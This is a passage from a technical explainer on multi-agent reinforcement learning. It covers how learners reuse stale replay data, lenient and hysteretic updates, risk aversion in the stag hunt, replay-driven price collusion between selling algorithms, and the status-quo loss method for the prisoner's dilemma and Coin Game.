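In the worked example, 200 of the 1,000 stored rounds carry 80% of the total weight, so a few unusual rounds among them can change the estimates a lot. A common rule of thumb for finding how many new rounds would be equally informative is to divide the number of stored rounds by their average squared weight. The average here is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so the 1,000 old rounds are about as informative as 308 new ones.

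The problem grows quickly with the number of co-players. If four co-players had each changed in this way independently, a round in which all four defected would have a weight of 4⁴ = 256. The average squared weight would be about 112, so 1,000 rounds would be worth only about 9 rounds.

The correction ratios also multiply over time when a method corrects whole sequences of moves. Foerster and colleagues avoid this because Q-learning updates one step at a time. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, could not avoid it because they store complete games, in their case two-player games with hidden information. They note that the variance of the weights grows with the length of the game and with how much the policies have changed, and so also with the size of the buffer. In Battleship, training diverged unless they capped the ratios. With caps, replay helped consistently in Leduc poker (a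 miniature form of Texas Hold'em) and in a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, but in their two largest games the learner did worse with replay than without it, which they attribute to the variance.

Capping the weights reduces noise but adds some bias. If the largest allowed weight in the worked example is 2 instead of 4, the co-player appears to cooperate a third of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The estimates are then 1.0 for C and 2.33 for D. The 1,000 rounds now provide about as much information as 424 fresh ones, so the estimates are steadier but slightly wrong. The cap does not help cooperation either, because both of the learner's actions are still evaluated against the same apparent co-player.

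### Labelling records by age

Foerster and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They left every record at full weight and attached a label, which they called a fingerprint, giving the training iteration and the exploration rate (how often agents were choosing at random at that point). The network takes the fingerprint as an extra input and learns how action values vary during training.

In the worked example, a learner with labels would estimate 2.4 for C and 4.2 for D under an early label, and 0.6 for C and 1.8 for D under a late one. It acts on the estimates for the current label. Defection has the higher estimate under both labels, so labels, like weights, do not favour cooperation.

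Such a crude label can be enough because the learner only needs to tell apart the co-player policies that generated the data in the buffer. Those policies follow a single path from the start of training to the present, so a position on that path identifies each one. One drawback is that once the policies stop changing, the network has to learn that many different labels go with the same values.

The 2017 experiment compared the two methods in battles from the video game StarCraft, either three marines against three or five against five. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the area around it. The team shared a reward for the damage it did and the health it had left at the end. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy and always attacked. Training lasted 2,500 battles, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The researchers limited the weights to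 between 0.01 and 2 and rescaled them for the number of agents.

Agents without replay did poorly throughout. Agents with ordinary replay did better in every case, so old records were useful even without correction. For networks without memory, adding the weights improved results a little and adding the labels improved them a lot. Using both was no better than using the labels alone.

The weights did badly because, once exploration had fallen, each agent's behaviour was almost deterministic, and most old records contained some move that a teammate would now hardly ever make. The large majority of weights were no bigger than the exploration rate, so the agents learned almost entirely from a small number of records. With labels, they kept learning from the whole buffer. The weights were also only approximate in this game, because each marine acted on observations that the others could not see.

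Networks with memory gained less from either method, and nothing in the three-marine battles. They could already infer a record's age from the play itself, since a battle full of aimless moves must come from early in training.

The networks were small by today's standards. The agents on the team had no conflict of interest, so the experiment is evidence about learning from stale data but not about whether selfish agents cooperate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still offers labelling as a remedy for stale multi-agent data, with the policy's version number as another possible label.

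### Partner weights in 2026

*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent paper that uses the weights to train two language models to work together. The Engineer writes a harness, a program that surrounds the other model and guides its work. The Solver then carries out a task under that harness. Both learn from the same signal, whether the task succeeded, so neither has an incentive to defect.

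The two can still become mismatched. When the researchers trained them in long alternating phases on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%. The drop was partly due to mismatch, as one saved harness lowered an earlier Solver's success by 4.0 percentage points and a later Solver's by 17.0. In one task, the later Solver cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the harness. With the harness, it ran out of time after 50 turns because the harness did not record that the sponge was clean and kept sending the Solver back.

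JoMoHa trains both models together and adds four measures to keep them coordinated. One, called Peer, multiplies each model's advantages by a weight based on its partner's half of the recorded attempt. The weight compares how likely the partner's current policy is to produce that half with how likely the partner's policy was to produce it when the attempt was recorded, and must lie between 0.5 and 2.

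These bounds are tight. In the prisoner's dilemma example, they would change the weights from 0.25 and 4 to 0.5 and 2, and the co-player would seem to cooperate half the time, midway between its old rate and its new one. Long texts can also reach the bounds easily. If the ratio is a plain product over words or word fragments, and each of 100 fragments has become 1% more likely, the ratio is 2.7. The weight may then show little more than whether the co-player has become more or less likely to act as it did.

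On ALFWorld, joint training without any of the four measures reached 88.5%. Adding Peer alone raised this to 92.0%, and adding any one of the other three instead raised it to between 91.5% and 92.5%. All four together reached 97.0%. Peer seems to help, but these results are no evidence that correcting for a changed partner matters more than, say, giving the Solver extra rounds of training.

*DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) uses opponent weights mainly to save computation. It looks for equilibria in games with continuous choices, such as where in a forest to post guards against illegal loggers. Most of these games are zero-sum, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating. The players choose actions with diffusion models, which refine random noise in 20 steps, so generating a new opponent action takes 20 runs of a neural network, while reweighting a stored one takes a single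 run. The weight is an estimate, because calculating the exact probability of an action under a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, and *DiffNash* caps it at 10.

Their ablation separates the effect of weighting the opponent's old actions, which corrects for changes in the other player, from the effect of weighting the player's own. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce in 30 markets, opponent weights made almost no difference to how fast play approached equilibrium, but they cut the number of network runs to about 66%. In the forest game with three guards and three loggers, the researchers measured the Nash gap, the total that the two sides could gain by each switching to its best reply. The gap was 787.1 with neither kind of weighting and 797.0 with opponent weights alone, a difference well within the margin of error. It fell to 300.7 when the players also reused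 and reweighted a few of their own past actions.

### What the learner has to know

Importance weights require the co-player's policy both when the round took place and now, whereas labels require only the training iteration and the exploration rate. Foerster, Wu, Wang and their colleagues could get these policies because they trained every agent themselves. A learner facing someone else's agent sees only its actions and has to estimate the probabilities from them. If the agent's true cooperation rate is now 20%, it could easily have cooperated two or six times in the last 20 rounds. The corrected value of C would then be 0.3 or 0.9 instead of 0.6.

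In a game this small, a learner with a good estimate of the current rate hardly needs the old records, because it can work out both values from the payoff table. Old records are more useful in games like StarCraft, where they also contain information about how the world responds to each action.

Even the learner's own past policy can be hard to recover. Companies often train language models asynchronously, with some machines generating play while others update the model. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the policy version needed to compute the ratio may then be missing, so the ratio's meaning is unclear even before anyone decides how to cap it.

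Collecting new data avoids the need for the ratios. *TeamTR* (2026) does this for teams of language models that take turns to update. It generates fresh play after each member's update, on the theory that errors from reusing old play compound as the team grows. A test with teams of two to eight kept the total amount of play fixed, so each update used a smaller batch.

Even fresh data and perfect weights describe the co-player only as it is today. If the co-player is also learning, the learner's next hundred defections may stop it from cooperating at all. Weights computed after those hundred rounds will reflect the change, but they won't show that the learner's defections caused it.

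## Learning more from some outcomes than from others

Importance weights depend on how the co-player has changed since a round took place. A learner can also weight rounds by their outcome, so that it learns more from good results than from bad ones. This makes sense if most of the bad results come from mistakes that the co-player will soon stop making.

### When a partner's mistakes hide the better action

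The stag hunt, the game that weighted rewards produced earlier, shows the problem. Two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both players get 5 if both hunt stag. A player who hunts stag alone gets −5, and a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 10p − 5 on average, so it is better than hunting hare only when p is above 0.7.

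Once both players hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare. But learners start by trying actions more or less at random, and against a random partner, hunting stag gives an average reward of 0 and hunting hare gives 2. Each player therefore learns to hunt hare, which makes stag even worse for the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a more general tendency for noisy independent learners to end up at the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, which in a game like this is the safer one, even if another equilibrium gives both players a higher reward.

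*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives an example with three actions, where both players always receive the same reward. If both choose a, they each get 10. If only one chooses a, they get 0. If neither does, they get between 5 and 7, depending on the combination of b and c. Against a random partner, a averages 3.3 and c averages 4.3, so learners that go by averages settle on c and get 7. Learners that go by the best result they have seen would choose a, because its best result is 10 and c's is 7.

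### Hysteretic and lenient learning

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), proposed a partial version of this optimism. Their learner compares each reward r with its current estimate and uses a smaller step size for bad surprises:

δ = r − Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + αδ if δ ≥ 0

Q(a) ← Q(a) + βδ if δ < 0, where β < α

In games with several states, the learner adds the discounted value of the next state to r, as in ordinary Q-learning. If β equals α, the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and if β is 0, the learner never lowers an estimate.

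A learner that values stag at 2, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, raises its estimate to 2.3 after a successful hunt and lowers it to 1.93 after a failed one. Ordinary Q-learning would lower it to 1.3. Over many rounds, the estimate settles near a weighted average of the payoffs in which each success counts α/β = 10 times as much as each failure. If its partner hunts stag half the time, the learner values stag at about 4.1, as if the partner hunted stag 91% of the time. The learner prefers stag as long as its partner hunts stag in more than 19% of rounds, compared with 70% for an ordinary learner.

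Matignon and colleagues tested the rule in the "climbing game", where players who try for the best joint action but fail to coordinate can incur a severe penalty. Over 3,000 trials, pairs of ordinary Q-learners ended on the best joint action 12.1% of the time, hysteretic pairs 99.5%, and learners that never lowered an estimate 95.8%. In a second game with two equally good joint actions, the learners that never lowered an estimate reached one of them in only 50.6% of trials, because the two players could pick different ones. Hysteretic pairs reached one in 99.8% of trials.

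Random rewards are another problem for optimists. An action that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing looks better to a full optimist than one that always pays 5. Lenient learning deals with this by being optimistic only at first. In Wei and Luke's version for repeated games, each action has a "temperature" T that starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% each time the learner uses the action. The learner always updates on a reward at least as high as its estimate. It updates on a lower reward only with probability

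1 − e^(−1/(θT))

and otherwise leaves the estimate alone. With the default θ = 1, it accepts about 2% of bad results at the start, 18% after 460 uses of the action and 87% after 920. By then its partner should have stopped choosing at random, so averages are a better guide.

Wei and Luke compared their method with six others on twelve games, and their method was in the top group more often than any other. But the right amount of leniency varied a lot between games. For the climbing game they raised θ to ten million, which makes the learner ignore nearly all bad results for the first 3,000 or so uses of an action.

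A simpler version of leniency has the learner collect several rewards for an action and update only on the highest. *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning* (Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls, 2011) tested this in a stag hunt that paid each player 1 if both hunted stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2/3 for hunting hare. To favor stag, an ordinary learner needs a partner who hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. That threshold falls to 42% if the learner keeps the better of two rewards, and to 20% if it keeps the best of five. In the experiments, lenient pairs reached the stag outcome from a wider range of starting points than ordinary pairs.

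Palmer, Bloembergen and colleagues (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied leniency to replay buffers. They first used it to decide which records to store, which worked poorly. They then stored every record with the leniency that applied at the time. If the learner later draws a record that would lower an estimate, it skips the record with that probability. The chance of skipping an early failure therefore stays the same however late the learner draws it. In a task where two agents carry an object together for random rewards, lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the best joint policy.

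All these methods assume that the co-player's bad moves are temporary mistakes. If a partner permanently hunts stag only 30% of the time, the hysteretic learner above values stag at 3.1 and keeps hunting it, although it loses 2 a round on average and could be earning 2 from hare. A lenient learner makes the same mistake at first but corrects it as the temperature falls. The partner's learning rule also matters. Wei and Luke cite earlier work in which lenient learners easily reached the best outcome with each other but struggled with partners that used entirely different algorithms.

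### Why optimism fails in the prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, a partner's bad move hurts only the player who hunts stag, so discounting bad results favours stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, a co-player's defection lowers the payoff of both of the learner's actions. The hysteretic rule therefore uses the large step size when the co-player cooperates (CC and DC) and the small one when the co-player defects (CD and DD). These weights depend only on the co-player's action, so, as shown earlier, they cannot make cooperation look better than defection in a game without memory.

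Optimism makes defection look even better. With α/β = 10, the learner values each action as if a co-player who flips a coin cooperated 91% of the time. Its estimates become 2.73 for C and 4.64 for D, so defection's lead grows from 1.5 to 1.91. A full optimist compares the best outcome it has seen for each action, which is 3 for C and 5 for D.

Letting the full optimist remember the last round does not solve the problem. Suppose the co-player has occasionally cooperated while the learner defected, both after CC and after DC. By replaying those records, the learner estimates that it can exploit the co-player forever, which is worth 50 at γ = 0.9. After mutual cooperation, it therefore values defecting at 50 and cooperating at only 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48.

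### Why caution can make cooperation harder

Researchers who want robust agents often do the opposite and penalise actions whose results vary. Ganguly and colleagues argue that this backfires in the stag hunt. Their risk-averse learner scores an action by its average payoff minus β times the standard deviation, where β now measures risk aversion rather than step size. Hare always yields 2, so it has no penalty and scores 2. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, stag averages 3 with a standard deviation of 4, so at β = 1 it scores −1.

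At β = 1, the partner would have to hunt stag about 94% of the time before stag scored higher than hare, up from 70% without the penalty. The paper's formula correctly shows an increase, but only to 75%, because it divides the increase by the payoff spread of 10, which should have cancelled out.

The researchers compared several attitudes to risk over 200 episodes, with partner noise of 0, 20 and 40%. At 40% noise, the final cooperation rate of risk-averse learners fell to about 0.5, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking learners stayed above 0.9. If noise means the share of the partner's moves that are random, a partner with 40% noise who otherwise hunts stag still does so 80% of the time, which is enough to keep a risk-neutral learner cooperating but not a strongly risk-averse one. The result supports the paper's warning about risk aversion, but not its other main claim, that partner noise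 destroys cooperation between risk-neutral learners.

Their remedy leaves the payoffs alone and makes the learner respond less to stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable. The learner keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag, and multiplies the advantage of each stag hunt by a "trust factor":

τ = 1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂))

Updates for hare stay as they are. At β = 1 the factor lies between 0.8 and 1, so it shrinks an update by at most a fifth.

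Whether this helps depends on the learner's baseline. If the baseline is exactly the learner's current average payoff, the trust factor changes how fast the policy moves but not its direction, and the threshold stays at 70%. In the paper's algorithm, the baseline is an average of past rewards, so it lags behind. Suppose the baseline is still 5 after a long run of successful hunts when the partner becomes erratic. Each failed hunt then produces a large negative advantage, which the trust factor shrinks, so the threshold drops to about 63%. If past rewards have averaged less than 2, the factor raises the threshold instead. The trust factor can therefore help protect existing cooperation but does little to start it.

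In a second set of experiments, learners with the trust factor at β = 1 hunted stag more than 92% of the time against a noisy partner, compared with roughly 75% for a standard policy-gradient method. (The paper labels β = 1 "risk-seeking" here, but "risk-averse" in the noise test.) That high rate is not obviously a success, because the paper describes a partner whose strategy was redrawn at random every round, which would make it hunt stag about half the time. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns 0 on average and hunting hare earns 2.

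These results cover only the stag hunt. For two other games, which the researchers call Chicken and pure coordination, they calculated thresholds but trained no agents. In their model, both games have the same structure as the stag hunt, with one safe action and one that is rewarded only if the partner also chooses it. Two of the three thresholds they list also don't match their formula, which gives 0.68 rather than 0.58 for the stag hunt and 0.55 rather than 0.45 for Chicken. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold to lower, because defecting always earns a higher reward.

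### Sellers that replay their losses

Competing sellers face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both cut prices. Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, studied learners that set prices in such a market, changing only which records the learners replayed.

In the main version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. Each sets a price, and the share of customers who buy from seller i is

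e^((2 − price of i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − price of 1)/0.25) + e^((2 − price of 2)/0.25) + 1)

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge about 1.473, the competitive price. If they maximise their joint profit, both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits per potential customer:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
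|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Each seller sees both prices from the previous round and picks one of 20 prices. Han's method, relative experience replay, then works as follows:

1. For every combination of situation and own price, the seller counts how often a rival has earned more than it did.
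2. It stores each round with the current count as a label.
3. It draws records for learning with probability proportional to e^(λ × priority), where the priority is either the label or its rank in the buffer.

This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. At λ = 0, every record is equally likely to be drawn. A positive λ favours choices that have often left the seller behind its rival, and a negative λ favours choices that have rarely done so. Han interprets these as tolerance of and aversion to being outperformed, respectively. The strength of the effect depends on the buffer size. With 1,000 records and ranks as priorities, 63% of draws come from the 50 records with the highest labels when λ = 0.02. At λ = −0.002, the lowest-ranked record is only about seven times as likely to be drawn as the highest-ranked.

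Tolerance led to high prices, and aversion led to competitive ones. Han measured the outcome with a profit ratio that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Sellers that used tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each situation and price, averaged a ratio of 0.83 at λ = 0.02. This corresponds to a price of about 1.76 if both sellers charged the same steady price. At λ = −0.002, most ratios were below 0, meaning that the sellers charged less than the competitive price.

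Han argues that high prices can only last if sellers tolerate some undercutting while they learn. A tolerant seller keeps revisiting the rounds in which a rival undercut it, and so keeps exploring high prices, while an averse seller prefers low prices because they rarely leave it behind its rivals. But because the counts never fall, newer records of a choice also have labels at least as high as older records of the same choice. A positive λ therefore favours recent play and a negative λ favours older play, which may account for part of the difference.

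For tabular learners, the comparison with λ = 0 also changes how replay is used. Han ran that case with a buffer of one record, which amounts to ordinary Q-learning without replay. In the other cases, the learners drew eight records at a time from a buffer of 1,000. Replay itself could therefore account for part of the gap between tolerant and ordinary sellers.

Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, provides a better comparison because Han also used a replay buffer at λ = 0. With λ = 0, prices stayed near the competitive level. A positive λ again raised them, but reaching monopoly profits required a much larger λ than with the table. Learning with a positive λ also took about half as many rounds as with uniform sampling.

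More sellers made high prices harder to sustain. With tabular learning and λ = 0.02, the average profit ratio fell from 0.83 with two sellers to 0.05 with three. Three sellers needed λ = 0.1 to reach 0.55, and six sellers reached 0.47 at λ = 0.2.

The method assumes that each seller can see its rivals' profits and that comparing them is meaningful. Han tested what happens when it is not by lowering the second seller's cost to 0.5. The competitive prices were then 1.372 for the first seller and 1.204 for the second, and the monopoly prices 2.198 and 1.698. These were the average final prices at λ = 0.1:

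| What the sellers compared | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Profit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1.785 | 1.870 | 0.53 |
| Price minus cost | 1.816 | 1.734 | 0.66 |

When the sellers compared profits, the seller with lower costs ended up charging more than its own monopoly price. Comparing margins worked better for the sellers, but it requires each to know the other's costs.

All the sellers in these experiments also used the same learning algorithm. Tolerant sellers kept prices high with partners from separate training runs, much more successfully than ordinary Q-learners did. Han's preliminary tests with sellers that used different algorithms gave more volatile results.

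Cooperation between the sellers harms their customers. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises what each buyer pays by 31% and cuts the share of customers who buy anything from 94% to 73%. Han points out that antitrust enforcement against collusion relies on evidence of communication, but these sellers never communicate. A designer who wants competitive markets would therefore want the learners to fail at the kind of cooperation that other researchers try to produce.

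### Replay that leads to equilibrium

*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) instead uses replay to make learners follow a chosen rule for revising their strategies. The rules come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of strategies in a population changes as members switch to more successful ones. The probability that a learner takes a given action corresponds to the share of the population using a given strategy.

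The learner keeps its last K rounds and sorts them by its own action, not by the joint action. It calculates the average reward for each action and for all rounds together, and feeds these into the rule. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, actions gain probability in proportion to how far they exceed the overall average, and those below it get no such gain:

π(i) ← π(i) + α ([r̄(i) − r̄]₊ − π(i) Σ [r̄(j) − r̄]₊)

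Here π(i) is the probability of action i, r̄(i) is its average reward, r̄ is the overall average, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum over all actions j keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. A second option, the Smith rule, compares actions in pairs and shifts probability from the worse action to the better one.

The averaging matters because these rules ignore negative differences. With only a few rounds of data, an action that is exactly average will sometimes look better than average and sometimes worse. The rules would reinforce it after lucky samples without weakening it after unlucky ones. Averaging over a large buffer keeps these errors small.

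Zhang and colleagues prove that two learners who both use the method with the same rule follow the path the rule predicts as the buffer grows and the step size shrinks even faster. The players' policies then hardly change over one buffer, so old records stay accurate. In the experiments, the buffer held 1,000 rounds and the step size was 0.00001. The proof requires the co-player to change slowly too, and does not cover one that learns quickly or uses another method.

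For zero-sum games, earlier theory shows that both rules lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. This guarantee also applies to the method, and its learners approached equilibrium in matching pennies and in versions of rock-paper-scissors. They also stayed near it when the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors slowly changed, while an older learning rule drifted so far that it did worse than random play.

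This convergence is to an equilibrium, which may not be cooperative. Players in zero-sum games have no joint gain to make by cooperating, and the only equilibrium in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. If both players start by cooperating half the time and the step size is 0.1, the first rule raises the probability of defecting from 0.5 to 0.5375, and the Smith rule raises it to 0.575. Under both rules, the probability keeps rising until the players always defect. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the same starting point leads both players to hunt hare, an equilibrium that pays them less than half of what they would get if both hunted stag.

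## Imagining that the current joint action continues

A learner can also add imagined rounds to its record. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) did this for small neural networks with a "status-quo loss" (SQLoss) in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that learners defect as long as one-sided defection seems possible, either to exploit the other player or to avoid being exploited. If nearly every round ended in mutual cooperation (CC) or mutual defection (DD), the learners would in effect be choosing between those two outcomes and would prefer CC.

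### The imagined episode

As in earlier examples, the learner's state is the last joint action. At each step, the learner supposes that both players repeat that joint action for κ more rounds before real play resumes. It draws κ afresh each time from the whole numbers 1 to 10, all equally likely. The imagined return is then

R̂ = r (1 − γ^κ)/(1 − γ) + γ^κ R

where r is the learner's reward from the last round and R is the discounted total of the rewards it really went on to receive. The first part of the formula adds up κ discounted copies of r. The rest is the real future, postponed by κ rounds.

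An ordinary policy gradient changes the probability of the action that the learner took next. The extra term changes the probability of repeating its last action, a′, in the current state s:

(R̂ − b) ∇ log π(a′ | s)

Here b is a baseline, which comes from a "critic", a second network that estimates the return from each state. The full update adds the two gradients:

θ ← θ + δ (α × ordinary gradient + β × imagined gradient)

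The step size δ was 0.005, and α and β are now weights on the two parts. When β = 0, the agent is an ordinary selfish learner.

### How it affects one-sided defection

The paper's payoffs are −1 for CC, −3 for CD, 0 for DC and −2 for DD, with γ = 0.96. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in any round, whatever the co-player does. If both players still choose at random, each averages −1.5 a round, so the ordinary return from any state is −1.5/0.04 = −37.5.

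If the learner draws κ = 5, the five imagined rounds are worth 4.62 times the last reward, and the postponed future is worth 0.815 × −37.5 = −30.6. With the ordinary return as the baseline, the four cases look like this:

| Last round | Imagined return | Difference from −37.5 | Effect on the learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −35.2 | +2.3 | Cooperates more |
| CD | −44.4 | −6.9 | Cooperates less |
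| DC | −30.6 | +6.9 | Defects more |
| DD | −39.8 | −2.3 | Defects less |

Imagined repetition makes defection look better to a player who has just exploited the other, because the five extra imagined rounds repeat the exploiter's payoff. The victim's five extra rounds each repeat a payoff of −3, so the victim starts defecting, which is what discourages exploitation.

In general, the extra term makes an action more likely if the last reward was above the learner's expected average and less likely if it was below. This is the well-known strategy "win-stay, lose-shift". Two players who follow it move from one-sided defection to mutual cooperation in two steps. After CD, the exploited player switches to defection and the exploiter keeps defecting, which gives DD. Both then do badly and switch, which gives CC.

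Defecting once against such a co-player gives rewards of 0 and then −2, while continuing to cooperate gives −1 both times. With discounting, the gain from defecting once is 0.04, compared with 1 against a random co-player.

### Does play go through DD to CC?

Badjatiya and colleagues claim that SQLoss moves play first to CC or DD and then to CC. The example is consistent with this, but the ordinary gradient still pushes toward defection. If α and β are equal and we average over all ten values of κ, the ordinary gradient at the random starting point lowers the cooperation parameter by 0.25 in every state. The imagined gradient raises it by 1.22 after CC and DD and lowers it by 3.67 after CD and DC. Learners that start at random should therefore move toward win-stay, lose-shift, as the claim requires.

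The claim fails if mutual defection (DD) is already established. A learner that always gets −2 expects −2, so imagining more mutual defection changes nothing, and the ordinary gradient keeps the learner defecting. If both players cooperate with the same probability after every outcome, cooperation after DD grows only when that probability is above about 17%. Play can pass through DD on the way to mutual cooperation (CC) only if the learners have not yet settled on DD.

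The paper introduces the baseline b only to reduce noise, but b also changes the average of the extra term. Its effects on the two actions do not cancel there, because the state already determines which action the learner would be repeating. All four imagined returns in the example are negative, so without a baseline the learner would become less likely to repeat its action, even after mutual cooperation. The critic must predict the real return, because if it learned to predict the imagined return instead, the extra term would average zero.

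### Results in the matrix games

The researchers trained pairs of learners on three repeated games, with 200 rounds per game and 20 training runs for each method. They compared SQLoss with selfish policy-gradient learners and with LOLA, an opponent-shaping method. Scores are discounted averages per round, so in the prisoner's dilemma −1 means full cooperation and −2 means full defection.

| Learners | Score in the prisoner's dilemma |
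|---|---|
| Selfish | −2.0 |
| LOLA | −1.2 |
| SQLoss | −1.0 |

The SQLoss scores dipped slightly at first, then rose to almost perfect cooperation, and varied little between runs. The dip is consistent with the players passing through DD, but average scores do not show which joint actions they took. The players learned to cooperate faster when the imagined episodes were longer, but raising the maximum κ above 10 brought no further benefit.

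In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In pairs of selfish learners, and to a lesser extent LOLA learners, one player ended up consistently beating the other, while SQLoss pairs averaged close to 0. Badjatiya and colleagues conclude that the SQLoss players learned to choose at random, as they should. But win-stay, lose-shift would give nearly the same score without any randomness. The winner would repeat its choice and the loser would switch, so the players would take turns winning in a predictable cycle.

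SQLoss pairs also reached the best outcome in a stag hunt. This version was easier than the stag hunt discussed earlier because each action averages −2 against a random partner.

### Grouping play to find the two actions

SQLoss needs exactly two actions, and in a game with moving pieces neither cooperation nor defection is a single move. The researchers' example was the Coin Game, the grid game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. Each agent could see the whole 3×3 grid and move left, right, up or down. To turn these moves into a choice between cooperation and defection, the researchers grouped recorded play by its outcome, with a procedure they call GameDistill:

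1. Two untrained agents play each other. Whenever an agent gets a reward, it stores the last three states of the game.
2. A network learns to predict both players' rewards and the coin's colour from each stored sequence.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the sequences into two groups according to the network's internal representation of them.
4. For each group, another network learns to predict the next move from the current state. The result is two "oracles", one that goes for the agent's own coins and one that goes for the other player's.

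During play, the agent chooses at each step which oracle to follow, and SQLoss treats that choice as C or D.

The procedure separated the two kinds of behaviour well. When a red agent played alone, it picked up 8.4% of the blue coins under the cooperative oracle and 99.4% under the selfish one. But sorting the records this way gives the agent a cooperative policy without any reason to choose it. It also requires more information than SQLoss itself. Badjatiya and colleagues stress that their agents cooperate without sharing rewards, but training the clustering network to predict the co-player's rewards requires access to them.

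With the oracles and SQLoss together, nearly every coin an agent picked up was its own colour. The share was much lower for LOLA and about half for selfish learners. This comparison favoured SQLoss, because LOLA had to learn from the raw moves. In a later version, *Status-quo policy gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) gave LOLA the same oracles. LOLA then cooperated more, but still less than SQLoss, so the oracles explain part of the original gap.

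### What came of it

The 2022 version presents the method as a model of status-quo bias, the human tendency to prefer the current state of affairs unless it is harmful. It adds results for Chicken, a stag hunt on a grid, and a four-player version of Braess' paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower. No other group seems to have published a replication.

Researchers kept using the Coin Game, but mostly to develop opponent shaping. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents in this game soon learned to always defect and that further training was very unstable. Outperforming LOLA in this game was therefore a fairly weak test.

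Badjatiya and colleagues trained a new SQLoss agent against each fixed co-player, which shows whether the agent can adapt during training. Later papers tested the robustness of agents that had already finished training. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* put its trained agents against a program that always goes for the nearest coin. *LOQA* (2024) tested ten trained agents against permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and agents from rival methods.

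The difference matters for SQLoss. If an agent learns win-stay, lose-shift by training with a copy of itself and then meets a permanent defector without further training, it will alternate between cooperating and defecting. It gets −3 when it cooperates and −2 when it defects, which is worse than getting −2 every round by always defecting.

### When the co-player does not answer in kind

The SQLoss formula assumes that the co-player repeats its last action for up to ten rounds, but the argument for why exploitation stops assumes that the co-player soon retaliates. The formula is accurate after CC, because two cooperating learners do repeat their actions. After DC, the exploiter's imagined episode is wrong if the victim retaliates, but the exploiter only needs to learn from the retaliation when it happens.

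The researchers tested two co-players who never change, both in the Coin Game:

- Against a permanent defector, the SQLoss agent learned always to defect.
- Against a permanent cooperator, it also learned always to defect.

Both results are what a selfish learner should achieve, and the formula predicts them. Against the defector, defecting earns −2, which is above the learner's average as long as it sometimes cooperates, so it repeats its defections. Against the cooperator, defecting earns 0, which is above average, and cooperating earns −1, which is below, so SQLoss leads the learner to repeat its defections and stop cooperating, even though its opponent cooperates.

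The paper does not report results against a co-player who flips a coin, which would be a harder test. The best reply is to defect every round, for an average of −1. With equal weights on the two gradients, the SQLoss learner would instead adopt win-stay, lose-shift and average −1.5. It would cooperate after CC and DD as if its choice affected the co-player's next move, which it does not. The weighted learner made the same kind of mistake earlier, but here the false link is between one round and the next.

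The paper does not test a naive learner either, and it is less clear what would happen. Suppose the SQLoss learner reaches win-stay, lose-shift while the naive learner is still choosing at random. After CC or DD, when the SQLoss learner is about to cooperate, cooperating lowers the naive learner's payoff by 1 in that round but makes the SQLoss learner cooperate again in the next, which raises it by 2. At that stage, the naive learner would therefore tend to move toward cooperation.

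This incentive disappears as the naive learner improves. Once it has learned to return to CC after a defection, defecting once gains it 0.04, and always defecting gains it 0.51 over the whole game. These gains are tiny because the temptation and punishment payoffs add up to exactly twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. A slightly larger temptation would make win-stay, lose-shift easy to exploit. If the naive learner drifts into permanent defection, the SQLoss learner's average falls to −2.5. Mutual defection at −2 is then better than its average, so the SQLoss learner stops trying to cooperate. The pair will probably end up in mutual defection, although they might cooperate for a long time first.

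### Is the imagined return a new objective?

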